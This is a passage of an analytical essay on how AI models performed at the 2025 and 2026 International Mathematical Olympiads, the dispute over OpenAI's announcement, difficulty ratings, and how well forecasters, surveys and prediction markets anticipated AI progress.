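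Cline, a company whose harness for AI models was part of the test, also ran eight models on the 2026 problems. Two AI graders marked the proofs without being told which model had written each one. After the first round, Cline found bugs in its harness and fixed them to give every model its best chance. This is a reasonable way to find out what the models can do, but Tao had warned about this kind of adjustment.

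Independent testing was harder in 2025 because neither company had released its gold-level model. MathArena could test only public models, and *MathArena* (2025) reports that they scored below 40%, or less than 17 of the 42 points. Outsiders could read the gold-level models' proofs, but they couldn't rerun the models to see how often they produced proofs that good.

### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

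OpenAI announced its result on Saturday, 19 July 2025, and Google followed on Monday. The IMO Board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their recognition. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in a statement quoted by Willison that his company had respected this request.

Brown replied that OpenAI had spoken beforehand to a board member who asked only that it wait until after the award ceremony, and that it had waited. He added that the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a Lean version of the contest. OpenAI had declined, he said, because it was working on natural-language reasoning, and nobody had offered it a natural-language option.

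Critics, however, said that the companies working with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. One coordinator for Problem 6 said the Jury and coordinators generally felt that OpenAI had been "rude and inappropriate". Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI, which had stayed outside the official arrangement, never heard about the longer wait. Google also announced before 28 July, but Hassabis said the IMO had given it permission.

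The dispute was mostly about courtesy to the students and gives no reason to doubt the score. But for two days, OpenAI's own grading was the only evidence that an AI had achieved a gold-medal score.

### Burnham's argument that the gold taught little

Greg Burnham, who wrote Epoch AI's articles on the contest, based much of his argument on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) rates problems in steps of 5, with an effective maximum of 50. A rating of 25, the middle of the scale, is typical of an IMO Problem 2 or 5 and is the lowest at which team members from top countries might conceivably have trouble. The ratings are subjective, but Chen is widely respected among olympiad coaches and contestants.

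| 2025 problem | Subject | MOHS rating | How the gold-level models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, using a lot of algebra for a step that people can see |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by grinding through it |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved the way people do |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved the way people do |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved the way people do |
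| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No correct answer |

The 2025 paper had one extremely hard problem instead of the usual two hard ones. Since 2000, only one other paper had five or more problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50. Official statistics support these ratings. Among all Problems 3 and 6 since 2000, the 2025 Problem 3 had by far the highest average score and the 2025 Problem 6 had the fourth lowest, according to the blog post in ilreb's thread.

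Suppose one system can solve every problem rated up to 30 and another every problem rated up to 45. They would both score 35 on the 2025 paper, but on a paper with problems rated 5, 10, 25, 30, 40 and 45, the first would score 28 and the second 42. The 2025 medals therefore showed only that the models' limit was between 25 and 50, and earlier AI systems were already in that range. AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that year's US olympiad.

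Burnham also read the proofs. Problem 3 was the hardest one the models solved, but it can be solved with the obvious approach. It concerns functions f on the positive integers for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a). Setting b equal to a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ. Trying prime numbers for a and b gives most of the rest of the solution, and the models' proofs followed this route with small variations. For Problem 6, the obvious guess of 4,048 is far from the best possible answer, and no language model found the right one. Proving that the right answer can't be improved is also a large task.

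Human difficulty ratings are an imperfect way to locate a machine's limit because the order of difficulty is clearly different for AI. MathArena found that no public model solved Problem 1, the easiest for people, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problem 3. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 and failed on one rated 35. Solving Problem 1 may therefore have been more of an advance than its rating of 5 suggests. Burnham himself thought it might be the most interesting problem of the six. People can see that removing a line along the triangle's side leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle, while the models that solved it needed paragraphs of algebra to show this. He guessed that they simply had more time to find the longer proof.

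The result also looks a little more impressive by the standards he set before the contest than by his verdict afterwards. In his preview for Epoch AI, he gave a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, or show real creativity. He wrote that solving either problem would be at least a leap forward in proof-writing. Two models then solved Problem 3. He had also said in advance that people would need to look at the particular problems, so it was fair to discount an unusually easy Problem 3. Still, anyone who had adopted his 5% forecast as written should have been surprised.

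### Reliable proofs from general models

Burnham accepted that five flawless proofs in a single submission were a real achievement. A model that proved each problem correctly four times out of five would get all five right only about one time in three. The public models were far from this. According to Epoch AI, MathArena gave Gemini 2.5 Pro four tries at each problem, and in each try the model wrote 32 drafts and picked the best in a knockout contest that it judged itself. With this help, it fully solved Problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on Problems 4 and 5.

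However, a model may make many attempts before its one submission. Deep Think explores several solutions in parallel, and neither company said how many drafts its model discarded. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using more computing power and choosing well among drafts. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed to have reached gold level using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a better harness and no extra training. Nobody had independently verified this when Burnham wrote, but it fits his view that the gold was an incremental step. Epoch AI later compared public models across several contests and attributed their remaining errors on moderately hard problems to unreliability.

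Anthropic's 2026 test is better evidence of reliability. Claude Opus 5's 24 proofs were all correct, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its success rate were below 88%. This calculation somewhat overstates the certainty, because four attempts at the same problem aren't independent and AI judges alone checked 18 of the solutions. Anthropic also had to rerun one attempt at a lower setting because the model had used up its output limit.

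The other reply to Burnham is that the type of system had changed. In 2024, Google needed a specialised prover, a separate geometry program and people to translate the problems. A year later, a single language model worked through the problems by itself, which is more interesting to people who care about abilities outside mathematics.

Before the 2025 contest, Burnham wrote that a gold from a language model would show that such models were getting better at proofs, which would help mathematicians but might not mean much beyond that. Afterwards, he added that the result didn't even show that language models had caught up with AlphaProof, because the 2025 exam had no problem close in difficulty to the one rated 40 that AlphaProof had solved. The company Harmonic solved the same five problems with a model that, like AlphaProof, writes formal proofs, so the scores gave no reason to prefer either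 approach.

The 2025 medals were weak evidence of generality mainly because the models were experimental and outsiders couldn't check the companies' descriptions of them. By July 2026 this had changed. Claude Opus 5, a general product that Anthropic also tested on programming, biology and legal work, solved all six new problems without tools. Its training data ended in May 2026, two months before the contest, so it can't have learned the solutions in training.

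### What the 2026 scores settled

The 2025 paper left open whether AI could solve problems with MOHS ratings between 25 and 50, and whether it could do so creatively. Ratings for the 2026 problems would help answer the first question. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), published the day after the contest, explains solutions to the problems but doesn't assign MOHS ratings.

The human scores are a rough substitute. Perfect scores were about as rare in 2026 (seven of 666 contestants) as in 2025 (five of 630), but the gold cut-off fell from 35 to 29. A contestant at the 2026 cut-off had lost 13 points, almost two problems' worth, which suggests that strong contestants often struggled with more than one problem. IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026) gives the results of a team that finished 57th. Out of 42 possible points per problem, its six members scored 38 on Problems 1 and 4,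 12 on Problem 5, 4 on Problem 2, and 1 each on Problems 3 and 6. One team is a tiny sample, but the scores fit a paper with the usual range of difficulty, including the hard problems that 2025 mostly lacked. If so, a perfect score probably means that models can now solve at least some problems in the gap.

Problem 3 illustrates what this required. Two players divide a stick of length 1. The first marks up to n points, then the second marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, starting with the first player. The solver must find how much of the stick the first player can guarantee getting.

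With one mark each, suppose the first player's mark leaves a longer piece of length L. The second player can cut this piece in half, which leaves the first player with 1 − L/2 in total. Alternatively, the second player can cut from it a copy of the shorter piece, which leaves the first player with L. The first player does best by making these equal:

L = 1 − L/2, so L = 2/3

The first player can therefore guarantee two thirds of the stick. For any n, the best opening divides the stick into pieces in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : … : 2ⁿ, which guarantees a share of 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

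The proof has to cover every n, so checking individual values of n isn't enough. Evan Chen also describes a common failed approach, in which the second player repeatedly halves the longest piece or trims it by the length of the next longest. His own proof instead compares all possible groups of pieces and shows that two of them must have nearly equal total lengths. The second player can then cut these two groups to match, so almost all their pieces cancel out. This looks closer to the creativity Burnham had hoped to test than anything the models solved in 2025.

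Full marks don't show how a model found its proof. AlphaProof's success on the 2024 problem rated 40 for difficulty seemed creative until people read its long case-by-case argument. The models' proofs from 2026 need the same scrutiny.

The 2026 scores also don't show that models can now solve problems rated 50. According to a comment in ilreb's thread, MaxProof, a system described in a June 2026 paper, got full marks on the first five problems from 2025 and zero on the sixth. Newer models might do better, but solutions to that problem have been online for a year, so a model that solved it now could be recalling one of them.

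Das concluded from his test that AI had moved "well past IMO math". The contest is now saturated, so it can't measure how far AI has moved beyond it or rank the models that scored a perfect 42.

Research problems leave more room to measure progress, but they raise the same question about creativity. In June 2026, experts met at Harvard for two days to grade AI-written proofs for a new test, and accepted those with only minor, easily fixed flaws. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the models were especially good at finding obscure references. Burnham had warned about this before the 2025 olympiad. A model that has read a little-known article containing the key step can solve a problem without having the new idea the problem was supposed to require.

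## How well milestones and scores were forecast

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced one of the fullest records of what people expected from AI at the olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted participants to forecast accurately and to write arguments that would improve other people's forecasts. According to an FRI post on the tournament, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

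By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. One of these was about olympiad gold, and three were about scores on MATH (contest problems with free-form answers), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened. The last column below compares the two groups in bits, as with the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

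| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Evidence in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |

The olympiad gold surprised both groups more than any of the benchmark scores did. The typical superforecaster had given it about a 2.3% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and the typical expert about 8%. Christiano had also given 8% that February.

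The experts did better on all four questions, and the last column adds up to six bits, a likelihood ratio of about 64. The evidence in their favour is much weaker than that, because the four outcomes were correlated. Language models improved faster than most people expected, and anyone who did not foresee this was likely to get all four wrong.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology. This made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, which helps explain why the experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall results. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while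 the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

FRI also compared people's forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants beat neither algorithm, although they did far better than a sample of the educated public. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm.

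FRI points out that many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Simple algorithms do well on such questions, so this result is weaker support for following trends than it seems. For olympiad gold, though, there was no trend to extend, and an algorithm that predicted no change would have been wrong.

### Missing by a wide margin after one year

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had begun testing forecasts of benchmark scores a year earlier. In 2021 he commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. When the first set came due in 2022, the best MATH score was 50.3%. On MMLU, forecasters had expected about 57% and the best model scored 68%. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt recalls that the forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely, and that he and other experts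 he talked to had also underestimated progress. The results on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, were less surprising.

A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's report on the first results, suggested that the forecasts missed partly because forecasters in 2021 had very little to extrapolate from. The commenter recalled only two MATH results, from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and neither used the later techniques of having a model write out its reasoning or choose the most common of several answers. Both techniques got more from a model without training a new one, so a forecaster who thought only about bigger models could easily overlook them.

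In the other comment, a participant complained that Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. They estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, their 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. But they were 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above their 95th percentile. The limit may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but it explains little of the MATH miss.

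Longer-range forecasts could be even less accurate. In 2021, Steinhardt had Alexander Wei, one of his doctoral students, forecast the state of AI mathematics in July 2025. Wei recalls in his announcement of OpenAI's olympiad gold, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that he predicted 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best model passed 30% by mid-2022, three years early.

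For the second year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022 and compared them with those from Hypermind, Metaculus and the participants in FRI's tournament. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The benchmark results came due on 30 June 2023, only eight months after FRI's tournament closed, so the superforecasters had trouble even over a short period, not only when forecasting almost three years ahead.

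### Better forecasts for 2025

The best record of forecasts for benchmark scores comes from a survey by AI Digest, a publication on AI progress. The 421 forecasters, who mostly found the survey through posts on X and a newsletter, predicted what the best scores would be at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks related to AI research. Some answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several of the scores at once, and others answered after. The table uses results from an analysis that Epoch AI published and wrote with the organisers.

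| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score before and after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
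| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench scores the code a model starts with as 0 and a human expert's result as 1, so a model that beats the expert scores above 1.

On all five benchmarks, the forecasts were closer than a forecast of no change after o3 would have been, though only slightly on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast there was seven points too high, predicting a rise of 16 points when the actual rise was nine. On Cybench, forecasters expected a rise of 27 points, and the actual rise was 47. Unlike in 2022, the errors didn't all go in the same direction.

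Forecasters' confidence was also about right. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and on average over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it. The proportion varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. But these figures depend on only five outcomes, so the same people could have looked much more or less calibrated in a different year.

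The median forecast for FrontierMath was very accurate, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. According to Epoch AI, people who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high. The starting score of 24% was also doubtful, because it came from OpenAI's own test and the highest score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7%. By Epoch AI's measurements, the score rose 22 points over the year, not the 17 implied by OpenAI's figure.

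Forecasters also had to guess what companies would publish. Many expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would draw scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this was one reason the forecasts were too low. Another was that many forecasters who explained their answers described how hard the tasks seemed without extending the trend in scores.

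Two of the results are imperfect checks on the forecasts. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its year-end score was partly a score on a different test. The RE-Bench result covered only five of the seven problems, and some people had forecast scores above 1.82, which Epoch AI calculates as roughly the highest possible.

The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true starting figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the $6.4 billion figure, but it grew to about 4.8 times that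 figure. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% confidence intervals contained the outcome.

Forecasters made the opposite error on public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Revenue and opinion are both continuous measures, so a question isn't easy to forecast just because it asks for a number. Forecasters did well on benchmarks in 2025, but not on revenue or public opinion.

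Javier Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators. Prieto doubts that some of these other measures are good indicators of AI progress. For example, many of the supercomputers in the computing questions mostly run numerical simulations.

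### Expert panels in 2026

Not every group forecast benchmarks accurately in 2025. In one round of its expert panel, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members to forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and other models produced new results. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

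A later round opened on 20 April 2026 and covered METR's 80% time horizon, for which the best value was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the time horizon at the end of 2026 and of the year it will reach eight hours.

| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Date for eight hours if growth continues at the pace of the first forecast |
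|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | September 2027 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | September 2027 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | December 2027 |

The last column is calculated from the experts' pace. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.18 doublings, and the experts allowed 255 days for it, or 216 days per doubling. At that pace, the next 1.23 doublings, from 3.4 to eight hours, would take 267 days.

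The public's two answers are almost ten years apart by this measure, and the experts' are more than two years apart. Both groups may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The medians may also come from different people, since someone in the middle on one question can be at an extreme on the other. Or people may think about a level and a date in different ways, and not check one against the other. In that case the form of a question can change the forecast even when the quantity is the same.

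All three median forecasts for the end of 2026 were below the range implied by METR's trend. METR's January estimates of the doubling time for the 50% horizon ranged from 89 to 196 days. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rates, it would rise from 1.5 hours to between 3.7 and 10.9 hours by the end of the year.

The starting point also changed while panellists were still answering. On 8 May, near the end of the survey, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its graph, so panellists who answered after that could partly look up what those who answered in April had to predict.

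Superforecasters were more cautious than experts about AI in 2022, but on this measure they expected faster progress than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier errors, though the panels may not contain the same people.

### How the expected date of human-level AI moved

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about a much larger milestone, "high-level machine intelligence." This means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers collectively gave a 50% chance of reaching it by the dates below, as reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.hu.

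| Survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

It is too early to check these forecasts against outcomes, but the revisions give some evidence of their accuracy. As with Christiano's estimates, people shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecast will move, so three revisions in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts gave dates that were too late. This evidence is weak because the last two revisions probably both resulted from the rapid improvement of language models.

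The respondents also changed between surveys. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that only 45 of the 740 experts in the 2022 survey had taken part in 2016. The organisers kept the wording and the definition of an expert the same between those two surveys. By December 2024, however, they were inviting authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so part of the change since 2022 may come from asking a different mix of researchers. The latest survey had a response rate of 10%, and its analysis included answers from 1,580 people. Its organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences where the survey found its names.

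The wording of the milestone affected forecasts more than eight years of news did. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2042. For AI that could automate every occupation, their 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. It is hard to see how any occupation could remain impossible to automate once machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Portfolio.hu reports that the team that ran the survey doesn't know why the gap is so large. Citing only the 2042 date leaves out a very different answer from the same group.

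The surveys also include smaller milestones that people can check sooner. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues describes these milestones as *feasible* by then, so someone scoring the forecasts would have to decide whether AI could have done a task even if nobody had tried it.

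People who tried to score the 2016 forecasts had trouble deciding whether some milestones had been met. In a discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, one person counted translation at the level of a bilingual human as achieved after a few quick tests of ChatGPT, and another reader disagreed. They also disagreed about the video game StarCraft, where Google DeepMind's AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of human players but not the champions. Forecasters' measured accuracy depends on such judgments, and fewer are needed to decide whether an AI has reached olympiad gold.

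### Are scores easier to forecast than milestones?

In FRI's tournament, both superforecasters and experts underestimated progress on benchmark scores and on olympiad gold. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 12% to the three benchmark outcomes and 2.3% to gold, while experts gave 30% and 8.6%. Scores still look easier to forecast than milestones, given these figures, the successful score forecasts for 2025 and the near-universal surprise at olympiad gold.

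Comparing the 2025 survey with the olympiad forecasts is unfair because the survey covered about a year and the tournament almost three, which left more time for surprises. The longer horizon can't fully explain the difference in accuracy, though, because forecasters in Steinhardt's contest missed badly after one year. Prieto also found no clear loss of accuracy on questions that resolved after about two years instead of less than one, although a moderate effect could easily go undetected with only a few dozen questions.

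The crowds also differed. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while FRI's superforecasters in 2022 were much more sceptical. People who expect it that soon are likely to forecast large gains, and 2025 brought large gains. Such a crowd would have looked worse if progress had stalled, so we can't tell from one good year whether it was skilled or had a bias that happened to match the outcome. However, AI Digest respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores no more accurately than those who expected it later, so enthusiasm alone doesn't explain the result.

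The amount of data is a better explanation. By the start of 2025, forecasters could look at results from many language models, and o3's results had just shown what the newest training methods could do. Forecasters of MATH scores in 2021, like forecasters of olympiad gold, had almost no results to extend. People predicted both scores and yes-or-no events well only when there was a recent trend. Continuous measures still have an advantage under this explanation, because each new model adds to the trend, but the advantage takes time to build.

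### What a fair comparison would need

Respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast benchmark scores and also whether OpenAI would, by the same deadline, raise its official rating of the risk from its models in several areas. They gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% to the same rise in model autonomy, and 30% to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. A fourth question became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

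The average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 = 0.26

The crowd's Brier score on the three threshold questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% every time. The crowd seems to have been good at forecasting benchmark scores, but three questions are too few to show that it was poor at forecasting thresholds, since its expected Brier score would have been 0.23 even if its probabilities had been exactly right. The thresholds also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, which is a different thing to predict from a benchmark result.

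A larger set of questions wouldn't help compare forecasts of numbers with yes-or-no forecasts unless the two had a common scale. For an earlier Metaculus tournament, Prieto reports an average log score of 1.77 on 11 resolved questions about numbers and 0.25 on 23 yes-or-no questions, where higher is better. These scores aren't directly comparable because questions about numbers leave much more room to earn a high score. A yes-or-no forecast can at most double the probability that a coin flip would give to the right answer, from 50% to 100%. Someone who correctly narrows a benchmark score from anywhere between 0 and 100 to a five-point range raises the probability twentyfold.

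Where a question sets its threshold also matters. Suppose a forecaster's prediction for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 is a bell curve centered on about 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The outcome is 40.7%, so the central estimate is almost exactly right. The same curve gives a probability for any yes-or-no question about the score.

| Question | Forecast | Answer | Brier score |
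|---|---|---|---|
| Will the best score reach 20%? | 91% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will it reach 40%? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Will it reach 50%? | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| Will it reach 60%? | 9% | No | 0.01 |

The forecaster looks excellent on the first and last questions and ignorant on the second, although all four answers come from the same beliefs. An accurate forecaster will do worst on milestones near the expected level of progress. People find those milestones the most interesting, so a record based on popular milestone questions can make good forecasters look poor.

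A fair comparison of milestone and score forecasts would ask the same people for both, about the same ability, with the same deadline and information. The organisers could ask for a probability distribution over the score and, separately, for the probability that the score will pass each of several thresholds chosen in advance. They could then work out the threshold probabilities that each distribution implies, and grade both sets with the Brier score. Averaging the Brier score over all possible thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score, a standard measure that doesn't depend on the choice of a single threshold. A random half of the forecasters should answer the threshold questions first, because people who have just drawn a distribution may read the probabilities off it.

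The test would also need to cover many abilities over several years, because twenty benchmarks in one year would tend to rise or stall together, as the four AI questions in FRI's tournament did. None of the records above comes close to this design. They suggest that informed people can forecast benchmark scores quite well a year ahead when they have a recent trend, but they don't show that the same people would do worse on milestones defined on those benchmarks.

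### Accuracy and views of long-term risk

The Forecasting Research Institute divided the participants in its tournament into four groups by their accuracy on near-term questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore gave little guidance on whose long-term forecasts to trust, which was one hope for such tournaments. Agreement about long-term dangers among the more accurate forecasters would have been a reason to lean towards their view.

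This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 38 questions had answers and many of them were about energy or weapons. With so few questions, luck strongly affects who looks accurate, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero even if a real one exists. Accuracy about the price of hydrogen may also have little to do with judgement about AI.

The AI Digest survey covered a narrower range of questions and had similar results. In forecasting the AI research benchmarks, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored −0.01 on average, and those who expected it later scored 0.06, where higher is better. A difference this size would often arise by chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* discusses what accurate benchmark forecasts might indicate about a crowd whose median date was 2030, but presents this as a naive reading.

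Epoch AI notes that people can expect human-level AI to arrive late either because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or because they think high scores won't mean very much. Ege Erdil holds the second view and disagrees on this point with Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects human-level AI much sooner. Both could predict next year's scores equally well, so those scores can't show which of them is right.

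The next questions from FRI's tournament resolve in 2030. They include labour-force participation in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software, which bear more directly on Erdil's view than another benchmark would. Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

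## How one olympiad result settled some forecasts and not others

When AI systems first reached gold level in July 2025, people had been forecasting the event for years through markets, bets and prizes. The result settled some of their questions with a yes. Others stayed open, including one in a market with $1 million of volume, where traders ended up almost certain that the answer was no.

The oldest version is the IMO Grand Challenge, whose rules require Lean proofs from an already released AI. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* followed the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* relied on published reports instead, and Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered only AI that outsiders could use. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI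 win a Gold Medal* (2021) has a similar restriction. The AIMO Prize is a $10 million fund for publicly shared AI models. Polymarket, where people trade with real money, tied its question to the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize.

| Question | Main conditions | Outcome or latest status |
|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean proofs, no partial credit, human time limits, open source before the first day | Inactive by November 2024 |
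| Manifold, on the bet | AI built before the contest; either man acknowledges success | Yes, after Christiano confirmed it |
| Manifold, on reported gold | 2025 paper, human time limits, reliable report by 20 August 2025 | The July announcements met its terms |
| Manifold, on public AI | AI that some outsiders could use before the contest | No, on 29 July 2025 |
| Polymarket, for 2025 | Gold shown by the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize | Last recorded trades at 99.9 cents for no |
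| Metaculus, on open-source AI | Open-source AI, most recent olympiad paper | Open in November 2025, with an estimate of 28 August 2026 |
| AIMO Prize, Grand Prize | Gold standard in an approved competition, public sharing | Apparently not among the awards reported in July 2026 |

### Christiano's rules

Christiano posted rules before the 2025 contest, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) praised as thorough. An AI could write formal or ordinary proofs and make any number of drafts, but it had to end with one proof per problem. It had 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. A company could grade its own proofs if Christiano found the grading defensible, so the bet didn't depend on the official confirmation that Google had and OpenAI lacked.

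The rules gave no partial credit. This made no difference in 2025, because the cut-off of 35 points equalled five complete solutions. In 2026 the cut-off was 29. According to the British Mathematical Olympiad, one British contestant won gold with exactly that score, from four complete solutions and one point on Problem 6. An AI that submitted the same work would have scored 28 under Christiano's rule and missed gold.

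Christiano also planned for incomplete reports. If a company said how long its system took on the problems it solved but not on those it failed, he would assume that the system divided its time equally. For example, if it solved Problem 4 almost at once, it would have 4.5 hours for the other two problems, or 2.25 hours each. A solution that took two hours would count, but one that took three would not.

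A company also could not make many full attempts and report the best. A system with a 2% chance of gold per attempt has an 87% chance of at least one gold in 100 independent attempts. However, Christiano allowed a company to divide its computing power among 100 approaches within a single attempt. If 100 companies each made one attempt, a gold by any of them would count.

### Would the 2024 problems count?

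Early in 2025, a trader called AdamK wanted someone to test OpenAI's new o3-mini model on the 2024 problems. Because the original wording covered any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, AdamK thought a gold on the 2024 paper should count, provided OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems.

Another trader, Eric Neyman, replied that the market should resolve no if o3 won gold on the 2024 paper but no AI built before the 2025 contest won gold on the 2025 paper. He argued that o3 wouldn't count because it didn't exist before the 2024 contest. A third trader pointed out that a model trained after a contest can repeat published solutions.

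Christiano said on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. His criterion had always required the AI to be built before the olympiad it took, and he expected Yudkowsky to agree. The decision was sensible because solutions go online almost immediately and outsiders couldn't check what o3 had been trained on.

Some ambiguity remained. Yudkowsky had predicted that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, which could include an AI built after the contest. Austin, who created the market, said on Manifold that he would let the two men confer but would resolve it yes if either confirmed success. A gold announced in November might therefore have settled the market in Yudkowsky's favour without meeting Christiano's terms.

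Christiano wrote that he would have given about 10%, instead of 8%, to a version of the question that allowed attempts on the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He would have given a far higher probability to one that allowed any past paper at any time.

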